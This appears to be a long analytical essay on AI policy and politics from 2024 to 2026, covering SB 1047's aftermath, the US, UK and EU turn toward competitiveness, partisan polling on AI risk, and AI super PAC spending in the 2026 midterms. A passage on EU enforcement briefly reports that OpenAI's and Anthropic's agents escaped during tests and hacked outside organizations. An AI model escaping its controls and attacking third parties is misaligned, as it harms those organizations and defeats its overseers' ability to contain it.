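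So far, the veto has meant a delay and weaker terms. By December 2026, three large states had laws on the most advanced models. One had restored audits, but none had restored the ban on unreasonably risky releases or the duty to be able to shut a model down. The delay also left a gap in incident reporting. In his order, Newsom asked how to extend incident reports to cover more cases in which developers lose control of their systems, such as the recent hacks. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model's autonomous behavior and the failure of its controls within 72 hours, if such incidents demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Companies might have disputed whether the hacks met that test, but the state would at least have had a rule to apply.

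### Whether a quieter campaign could have passed the bill

Supporters of the early caution could argue that a less conspicuous bill, without a sponsor known for warning of extinction, might have kept Pelosi, Lofgren and Li neutral. Newsom would then have found it harder to veto a bill that most legislators in his party supported. He waited until the day before his deadline to veto SB 1047, which is slight evidence that he found the decision difficult.

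But the advocates could not have kept the bill quiet. Legislators publish bills and hold hearings on them, and companies employ people to read them. A developer facing a penalty of $10 million or more has reason to object however politely the sponsors behave. Much of the publicity also came from opponents. Andreessen Horowitz wrote its August letter in response to Wiener's complaint about the firm's earlier public statements.

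SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of the quieter approach. Wiener waited for an expert report, built the bill around promises companies had already made, and dropped the Center for AI Safety as a sponsor, and the bill became law. But he had also given up most of what companies disliked in SB 1047, so nobody can tell how much the change of tone contributed. SB 53 still lost safety and liability provisions to lobbying. If publicity had been the main obstacle, those provisions should have had a better chance in 2025.

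A quieter campaign could probably have passed something like SB 53 a year earlier. It would have been much less likely to pass SB 1047 with its liability and its ban on risky releases intact, because those parts threatened companies most. Newsom came closest to accepting rules that strong in the autumn of 2026, when AI was getting more public attention than ever.

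## Why governments turned from safety to competitiveness in 2025

National governments also changed course in 2025, while California was settling for a weaker law. The United States revoked its main federal AI policy, Britain took the word "safety" out of the name of its AI institute, and the European Union began postponing parts of its AI Act. People who regret the publicity of 2023 can count this shift as its most harmful effect. The governments gave other reasons in their documents, though these may not be their real ones.

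### What Trump revoked

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The part that mattered most to AI risk advocates made developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government under a law from the Korean War (Defense One, 2024). This requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that SB 1047 later used. But the order mainly dealt with the government's own use of AI and with standards that could help businesses adopt the technology (Fortune, 2024).

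Two days after the signing, Vice President Kamala Harris presented the order at Britain's AI safety summit and steered the discussion away from extinction. When an elderly man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

Trump soon promised to cancel the order. At a rally in Iowa that December, he linked the promise to a ban on using AI to censor Americans (Washington Examiner, *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*). In the platform it adopted the following July, the Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise and accused the order of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. The two-sentence passage follows a defense of crypto and doesn't mention catastrophe or the people who warn of it.

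Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review the government's actions under Biden's order, undo any that hindered the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, calls this a "fundamental reorientation" away from managing risk.

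### The Paris summit

In February, Vice President Vance explained the new policy to other governments at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the British meeting. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He wanted to talk about opportunity instead, and said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

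About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Deseret News (2025) reports that Vance also condemned content moderation as "authoritarian censorship". The British government, by contrast, said it refused because the statement was too vague about global governance and did not properly address the harder questions of national security. Some people worried about catastrophe were also disappointed that the statement said so little about the most serious dangers, so Britain's refusal is poor evidence that it had stopped caring about them.

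Vance gets too much credit for shifting attention from safety to competitiveness. The French organizers had chosen the name "AI Action Summit" before Trump won the election. According to the University of Arizona's *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (2025), the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted an optimistic summit about innovation and investment, and Vance endorsed that emphasis. The Associated Press's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reports that the organizers also hoped to attract more money to European AI companies.

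### New names for the safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute around the time of the 2023 summit. Three days after the Paris meeting ended, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed his country's institute (UK government, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, 2025). The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American one in June (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

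| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Dangers it still studies | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hidden backdoors in AI systems |
| What the government ruled out or attacked | Work on bias and freedom of speech | "Censorship and regulations" in the name of national security |
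| New work | A team on criminal misuse, including fraud and child abuse images | Comparing American and foreign AI, and resisting "burdensome" foreign rules |

Kyle said that the British institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* described a significant departure from the original mandate, which had covered risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The institute dropped bias and misinformation but apparently kept loss of control. Ten days after the renaming, a minister warned in a statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025) that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing AI, and called the institute critical to dealing with them.

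The American change went further. Lutnick told his center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and loss of control was not among his examples. The agency responsible for testing now also had to promote American AI, which could tempt officials to play down bad results. Even so, the testing continued. A government task force on AI and national security grew to include more than 10 agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Chris MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, even welcomed the announcement as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

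Britain's plans for legislation fared worse. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

### From the Action Plan to the order against state laws

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It told agencies to remove regulations that slowed AI, speed up data center construction, and sell American AI abroad. It also proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidelines on managing AI risk.

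Some of the plan could have come from AI safety researchers. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain their models' behavior, and called for research on understanding and controlling them. It also called for tests of whether advanced models could help people build weapons, and for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. But these were recommendations, and they didn't require developers to do anything about loss of control.

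The administration next targeted state AI laws. Congress declined twice that year to block them, and on the first attempt the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium. In December Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The order put pressure on states but could not override their laws, which only Congress or the courts can do. It singled out Colorado's law, which concerns discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, for criticism.

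According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government, Bloomberg reported that Andreessen Horowitz helped shape this order, and a former White House official said that the firm's chief lobbyist could veto AI proposals. The month before the order, Andreessen had written that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer". The former official was anonymous and may have exaggerated, but *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) also describes the firm as a key adviser to the White House.

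The order did not stop states from regulating AI. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its audit requirement the following summer.

### What the EU delayed and what it enforced

In the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its 2022 proposal for a directive on AI liability. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The Commission said it saw no prospect of an agreement.

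In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The AI part postponed the duties due to take effect in August 2026 for "high-risk" systems, the AI Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit and education. The Council of the EU's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules* lists the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products. According to HaystackID, a legal services company, the European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Legislators also used the package to ban AI tools that make nude images of real people without their consent.

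The official reason for the delay, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, was that the technical standards companies needed to know how to comply were not ready. But industry had also asked for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, requested a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but it proposed a similar delay four months later.

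The omnibus did not change the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, as the German law firm Heuking (2026) notes. These rules matter most to people worried about catastrophe, because they require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

The AI Office started quickly. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra ones for the most powerful models. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

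The first real test of these powers came after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped and hacked outside organizations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's annual sales. Some lawyers think the cases will fail because the AI Act exempts research and both escapes happened during tests.

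Europe's turn from safety to competitiveness mostly affected rules about everyday uses of AI, while the turn in the United States also affected rules on the most powerful models.

### DeepSeek, China and the order of events

The dates don't support the explanation, often given, that DeepSeek caused the turn. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model called R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to the best American models, apparently at a much lower cost, and a week later the shock cut the chipmaker Nvidia's market value by almost $600 billion in a day.

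| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises to cancel Biden's order |
| July 2024 | The Republican platform repeats the promise |
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi publishes a report on Europe's weak competitiveness |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the election; EU leaders call for a "simplification revolution" |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan |
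| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump takes office and revokes Biden's order |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares collapse |

All three governments had committed to the new direction before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek. Trump's replacement order of 23 January mentions neither the company nor China. But DeepSeek gave people a good argument for going further. When OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state laws that March, it cited DeepSeek as proof that America's lead was small.

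Rivalry with China began before American policy changed in 2025. Biden restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. GZERO Media quotes Harris telling her party's convention in 2024 that "America, not China" should win the competition for the century. Because both parties took the rivalry seriously, it can't explain why policy changed when one replaced the other, though it probably made the change easier to defend.

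### What changed policy in each place

The election best explains the change in the United States. Harris had presented Biden's AI order to the world and was very unlikely to revoke it, while Trump had promised for more than a year to do so. Trump also revoked so many of Biden's orders that he might have revoked this one regardless of its content.

But a change of president had not always meant a change of AI policy. Trump signed two orders on AI in his first term, including one on "trustworthy" AI in government, and Fortune notes that their policies carried over under Biden. The size of Biden's own order may be one reason the subject became more partisan between 2021 and 2025. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, the analyst Adam Thierer called the Republican promise "an unsurprising backlash" to a president making AI policy alone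 through "a massive executive order".

The investor Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz discussed the repeal with Trump at a dinner and endorsed him in July 2024, seven months after the rally in Iowa. They can't have given him the idea of repealing the order, though they could have helped decide what replaced it. Their endorsement was not only about AI. Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) describes their anger at the Biden administration's treatment of crypto, which Andreessen called "a brutal assault on a nascent industry".

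Britain turned to competitiveness under a Labour government, so American-style party loyalty can't be the reason. Kyle repeatedly mentioned growth when he announced the renaming, and in the same document he announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI in public services. The government badly needed economic growth and had just published a plan to get it from AI, so it had little reason to frighten off investors. Trump's election probably mattered indirectly. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to stay in line with Washington.

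The European case is the clearest, because the Council explained where the policy came from. In 2024 Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker, reported that Europe had fallen behind the United States in productivity, largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and that excessive regulation was part of the problem. EU leaders called on the Commission to act on his report and a related one by Enrico Letta. By mid-2026 the Commission had produced ten packages to simplify European law. They covered AI but also farming, chemicals, cars, defense and food safety, and most of these other industries had seen no campaign about human extinction.

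### Whether governments were reacting against AI risk advocates

Officials mostly spared the work that people warning of catastrophe cared about most, so punishing those people was probably not their main aim. Kyle dropped bias and free speech but kept weapons and cyberattacks. The Action Plan removed misinformation and diversity but called for research on controlling AI, and the EU postponed rules on hiring while enforcing rules on the most powerful models. The concerns that lost most in 2025 were largely those of the AI ethicists who had accused the risk advocates of distracting people.

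The American evidence is more mixed. Trump did abolish the requirement to report safety tests, which was the federal rule closest to the advocates' concerns. Andreessen had objected to government scrutiny of models that used more than a certain amount of computing power. He also said he decided to back Trump after meetings in spring 2024 at which officials described a future with a few large, tightly controlled AI companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. Altman, who had also met with the administration, told an interviewer he had never heard anything like that, TechCrunch reported. If Andreessen's account is even partly right, fear of the advocates' preferred policies helped Trump win a rich supporter.

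At a Senate hearing in July 2024, Vance also worried that concern about AI's harms was justifying rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents", and he repeated the point in Paris. This was the accusation of regulatory capture again, and it gave Republicans a reason to distrust warnings about catastrophe in particular.

Biden would probably have signed an executive order on AI even without the warnings of 2023. His science office had drafted an AI "bill of rights" against discrimination and other harms before ChatGPT came out, and those were the ideas Republicans called left-wing. Without the warnings, the order might have lacked the requirement to report safety tests, but Trump would still have had most of the same reasons to revoke it. The advocates' bigger mistake was to rely on an order that the next president could revoke on his own, and they could have made that mistake without any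 publicity.

AI risk advocates did lose some prestige. In 2023 a politician could gain respect by hosting a summit on AI safety, but by 2025 governments were dropping the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Publicity had helped make the word well known enough to be worth attacking. But officials often attacked it because they took it to mean censorship, which AI risk advocates had never meant by it.

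### Whether officials raced because they thought AI was powerful

Karnofsky feared that people would accept the first half of the warning, that AI could be enormously powerful, and conclude that their own side must build it first. Trump's orders and the Action Plan read a lot like that reasoning. They emphasize dominance and winning, with little about what happens if everybody races.

The strongest evidence for the mechanism Karnofsky described comes from Congress rather than the White House. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises legislators, called in its first recommendation for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. Aschenbrenner had urged a similar race in his essays a few months earlier.

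The administration's behavior in 2025 fits less well with a belief that the first country to build superhuman AI would rule the others. Vance compared AI to the steam engine (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*), which changes an economy over decades and doesn't give one country permanent control of the world. By August, Sacks and Krishnan were dismissing talk of imminent human-level AI. In December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, one of the best available for training AI. He would have been very unlikely to do this if he had held that belief. He seems to have thought of AI as a huge industry in which American companies should have the largest share.

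European and British officials believed something similar. They wanted growth and feared that other countries would get most of it. They could have that fear without hearing about superintelligence, and Draghi's argument would apply equally well to other industries, such as batteries.

Where officials did come to believe in AI's power, advocates were only one influence. Officials had seen what the technology could do through ChatGPT, companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on it, and investors were describing its promise over dinner. Trump's only mention of AI in his 92-minute speech to the 2024 Republican convention was about how much electricity it would need, a point he had made a month earlier on a podcast with a group of venture capitalists. Advocates had more influence on Sunak and Biden, who became more cautious after hearing about the danger, the opposite of how Karnofsky's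 friend reacted. Both leaders also wanted their countries to stay ahead, however.

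## Whether AI risk became a partisan issue

The party divide that those wary of publicity had feared was only partly visible by December 2026. Republican and Democratic voters both supported most of the safety rules that pollsters described to them, but they disagreed about AI companies, Donald Trump's AI policy and, increasingly, how serious the danger was. Politicians disagreed most about data centers.

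### How worry about AI changed sides

In June 2025 Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among Republicans, 50 percent were more concerned than excited, as were 51 percent of Democrats (Anderson and Bishop, 2025).

This apparent agreement probably reflects two opposite trends that crossed around the time of Pew's survey. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021, when only 31 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. In the summer of 2023, a few months after the public warnings about extinction, about 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Republicans then became less worried and Democrats more so.

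The warnings of 2023 therefore didn't turn Republicans against the idea that AI is worrying, at least not immediately. This evidence is indirect, because people asked about AI in daily life may think of chatbots and job applications rather than extinction. Pew also found that the share of people who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26 percent in December 2022 to 33 percent the next summer, 40 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025. The increase was fairly steady, so the warnings probably weren't its main cause.

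### Why opinions of AI companies split

Trust in the government to regulate AI has changed much more. In 2024, while Joe Biden was president, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats had become the more skeptical party, with 74 percent lacking confidence compared with 61 percent of Republicans, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). People generally trust a government more when their own party runs it, so the question partly measures what they think of the president. In the spring of 2025, more Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States.

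Opinion of AI companies also became more partisan. In 2024 the two parties had almost equally little confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Axios reports that the gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X.

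Most people know little about how a company tests its models, so they judge it partly by the politicians it associates with. Trump and the industry's executives supported each other. Democrats also had a more practical reason to distrust the industry, since 40 percent of them expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32 percent of Republicans.

A question about whether AI might destroy humanity gives voters much less indication of where their party stands. It names no politician, and prominent people in both parties have warned of the danger, including Bernie Sanders on the left and Steve Bannon on the right. In a Politico poll of September 2026, which Hashim and colleagues cite, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The same share of Trump voters and Kamala Harris voters, 17 percent, thought it almost certain.

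*Trump and AI* (2026), another poll from the same week, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax. Democrats and Republicans differed much less over AI safety than over Trump's handling of AI. Asked for their top priority on AI, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans chose safety over innovation. But 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 4 percent of Democrats. Even among Republicans this was a weak result for Trump, because 77 percent of them approved of his performance as president.

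### Where fear has begun to divide

The parties disagree about AI's risks as well as about AI companies. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the latest figures as 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives. In late September 2026, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

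The wording explains some of the difference from Politico's result. People can agree that a risk exists and still disagree about how much it troubles them, and liberals and conservatives are not quite the same groups as Harris and Trump voters. But wording alone is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap that did not exist three years earlier.

The early worry, however, was that publicity would make AI risk a left-wing cause that conservatives rejected. If that had happened, fewer conservatives should now be afraid. Their concern has barely changed, while liberals have become much more worried. Liberals may fear AI more because they distrust the president who oversees it and the companies close to him, but none of these polls tests that explanation.

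Democrats and Republicans disagree less when pollsters ask about specific rules. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. In it, 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. Offered a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose the standards. Only 16 percent of all voters, and 20 percent of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The parties differed most on export controls, which Republicans favored more than Democrats did.

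As in the institute's polls on SB 1047, the wording probably inflates the support. This matters less when comparing the parties, since Democrats and Republicans heard the same questions. An academic survey of 2,519 adults also found little difference between the parties. In October 2025, 49 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans thought AI was very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

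| Question | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Summer 2023 | 46% | 59% | Anderson and Bishop |
| The same question | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | Anderson and Bishop |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | October 2025 | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | February 2026 | 65% | 53% | Pew Research Center |
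| More concerned than excited about the growth of AI | June 2026 | 61% | 52% | AI Policy Institute |
| AI's risks are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| Prioritize safety over innovation | September 2026 | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | September 2026 | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

### Republicans who broke with the White House

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, proposed removing that provision, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to block state laws, voted with the majority once he had lost.

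Senators had many reasons to vote this way besides fear of catastrophe. Blackburn was worried about children's safety online and about AI copying musicians' voices, a major concern in Nashville. Many Republicans also believe that states should make their own laws. And senators gain little by supporting a measure that is clearly going to fail, so the margin exaggerates how united the Senate was. But David Sacks had backed the moratorium from the White House, and two years after the warnings about extinction, almost no Republican senator sided with him.

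Some Republicans went further. In September 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, proposed that developers submit their most advanced models to federal testing before release. That December, Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, proposed state rules on chatbots and data centers and argued that a presidential order could not stop states from legislating.

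A year later, Republican leaders still disagreed. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, describes Trump as committed to building fast and regulating little. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium but wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI laboratories to meet and agree on a common approach to safety. John Thune, the party's leader in the Senate, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to require companies to test for and report catastrophic risks. Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk". Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan and an ally of Trump, said a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him that AI development had to slow down.

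Rogers was running in a swing state seven weeks before an election, and Hashim and colleagues suggest that Republicans in tight races were distancing themselves from an unpopular position. If so, their concern would be less reliable after the election. It would also mean that these candidates expected to win more votes by worrying about AI than by repeating the president's message.

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent, but on little else. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to demand evidence.

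Just after the midterms, Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) described a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster) based on votes and public statements. The party averages were close on safety, regulation, national security and jobs, and far apart only on data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Averages can hide deep disagreements within a party, as Sanders and Gallego illustrate, but if AI safety had become a test of party loyalty, the party averages on it should have been further apart.

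### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The administration did start one bitter dispute with Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety. Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and the company refused to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label officials normally apply only to firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

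Republicans in power were punishing a company for putting limits on AI, but the quarrel was over the terms of a contract, so it supports the early caution less than it first seems to. Anthropic could have had the same quarrel if its executives had never mentioned extinction, because any supplier that tells the Pentagon how it may use a product invites a dispute. Its reputation may still have made the quarrel worse. Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering only a few months earlier, so officials already regarded it as an opponent.

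Voters don't seem to have taken sides by party. In the 2026 reputation ranking, Anthropic came 15th overall and OpenAI 68th, and Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats were only 1 point apart. If voters judge companies partly by their political allies, Anthropic's defiance of Trump should have raised its score among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans. Perhaps neither group had followed its dispute with Trump closely. Republicans may also have their own objections to mass surveillance.

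### Two networks with an arm in each party

In August 2025, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that supports light regulation and a federal law overriding state AI laws. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, then helped set up a rival network, Public First, to support stronger rules. Most of its money comes from Anthropic. Both networks have one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

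Super PACs have to report their spending to the Federal Election Commission. Citation Needed compiled the filings up to July 2026:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by its super PACs | $75.8 million | $9.2 million |
| Spent on campaigns | $24.7 million | $20.8 million |
| For Democrats | $7.2 million | $15.6 million |
| For Republicans | $9.3 million | $4.7 million |
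| Against Democrats | $8.0 million | Nothing |
| Against Republicans | Nothing | $0.1 million |

Public First appears to favor Democrats heavily because about $15 million of its spending went to one Democrat, Alex Bores. Outside his race, it had spent far more on Republicans than on Democrats. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Democrats, nearly all of it to oppose Bores. Without his primary, neither network would look much like an arm of either party.

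The industry's advertisements support the same conclusion. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one from Leading the Future's Democratic arm that praised a candidate in Utah because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement. The network also supported a Republican in Texas, whom an advertisement called a "MAGA warrior". The donors were appealing to each side's loyalties to win friends in both parties. They had a strong reason to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, because an industry protected by only one party would be in trouble whenever that party lost.

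These filings do not give a full account of the money. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. That is almost twice what its super PACs had reported by July. The larger figure may include pledges, or money held by an affiliated nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Public First's super PACs had spent more than twice what they reported raising, probably because they must report large expenditures within a day or two but donations only later.

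The final recipients are also hard to trace. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that Leading the Future's two partisan arms hid how they spent their money by paying shell companies. The Intercept put the sum at more than $30 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

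### Alex Bores's defeat

The Manhattan district where Bores ran for Congress is so Democratic that the primary mattered more than the general election. He finished second in the primary on 23 June 2026, behind Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against the candidate, who had regulated the AI industry, but *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups in favor of AI safety spent about $19 million supporting him. Other totals are lower, apparently because they leave out some of the smaller groups, but all of them show his allies outspending the industry by a wide margin. His defeat is therefore poor evidence that industry money can end the career of anyone who regulates AI, though accounts of the race often present it as the industry's revenge.

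Lasher had been the favorite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to support him. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. He told the two sets of AI donors, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". So the seat went to another Democrat who wanted to regulate AI, and the industry gained at most a warning to other politicians.

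Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the industry created Leading the Future in response to Anthropic's work on AI laws. "Absent Anthropic trying to advance those laws," he said, none of it would necessarily have happened. Kovacevich speaks for technology companies and may like to think that a rival approach provoked the fight. If he is right, though, the trigger was an attempt to pass binding laws, not the publicity.

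The race divided Democrats from one another more than it divided them from Republicans. Bores thought the spending had mainly raised the profile of AI, the opposite of what Leading the Future's donors were paying for.

### The November results

In the midterm elections of November 2026, Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million of spending by AI super PACs over the whole election cycle. Groups that wanted stronger rules or attacked the industry's influence spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a different tracker that puts the total at $79 million. One count of the filings shows $3.2 million of support from Leading the Future for Darline Graham, a Republican senator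 from South Carolina, while press reports put the figure at $4.8 million.

Graham lost, as did the other two Republicans whom Leading the Future backed in competitive races. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry, but most of the Republicans it backed lost too. The table covers the general election races that Gage names for the two networks, except Leading the Future's safe seats.

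| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Backed by Leading the Future | 1 won, 0 lost | 0 won, 3 lost |
| Backed by Public First | 4 won, 0 lost | 1 won, 4 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, so a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did. One Florida district allows an unusually direct comparison, because Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, and Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Voters there were almost certainly choosing between a Democrat and a Republican in a very good year for Democrats, so the result is little evidence that they preferred AI acceleration to safety.

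Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, claimed a perfect record because all 11 candidates they opposed had lost. The Ohio senator Jon Husted is on both groups' lists, so there were only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. Newsweek's finding that 13 of 15 defeated House Republicans were AI boosters has a similar weakness, because it means little unless boosters were less common among the House Republicans who kept their seats.

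Michigan's Senate race is even harder to interpret. A group that supports the AI industry spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers, who had called for AI to slow down, and he lost.

### Anger over data centers

Voters were clearer in local ballot measures, opposing data centers in 40 of 41. Nearly 20 of those measures were in Ohio, and the only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Most such measures reach a ballot because residents already object to a project, so these results overstate national opposition. But in a Gallup survey that May, seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community.

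Democratic candidates used this anger, running advertisements against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 races for Congress and governor, according to an analysis in Semafor quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Annie Andrews, who beat Graham in South Carolina, called Graham "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about Trump's data center than about the cost of living. Voters could agree with these attacks without believing that AI might escape human control.

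In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A ranking by the pollster David Shor that September placed AI only 22nd among voters' most important issues. These results don't necessarily conflict, because people asked about a single subject are more likely to say it mattered than people who have to compare it with prices and health care. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so someone worried only about an electricity bill could have answered yes.

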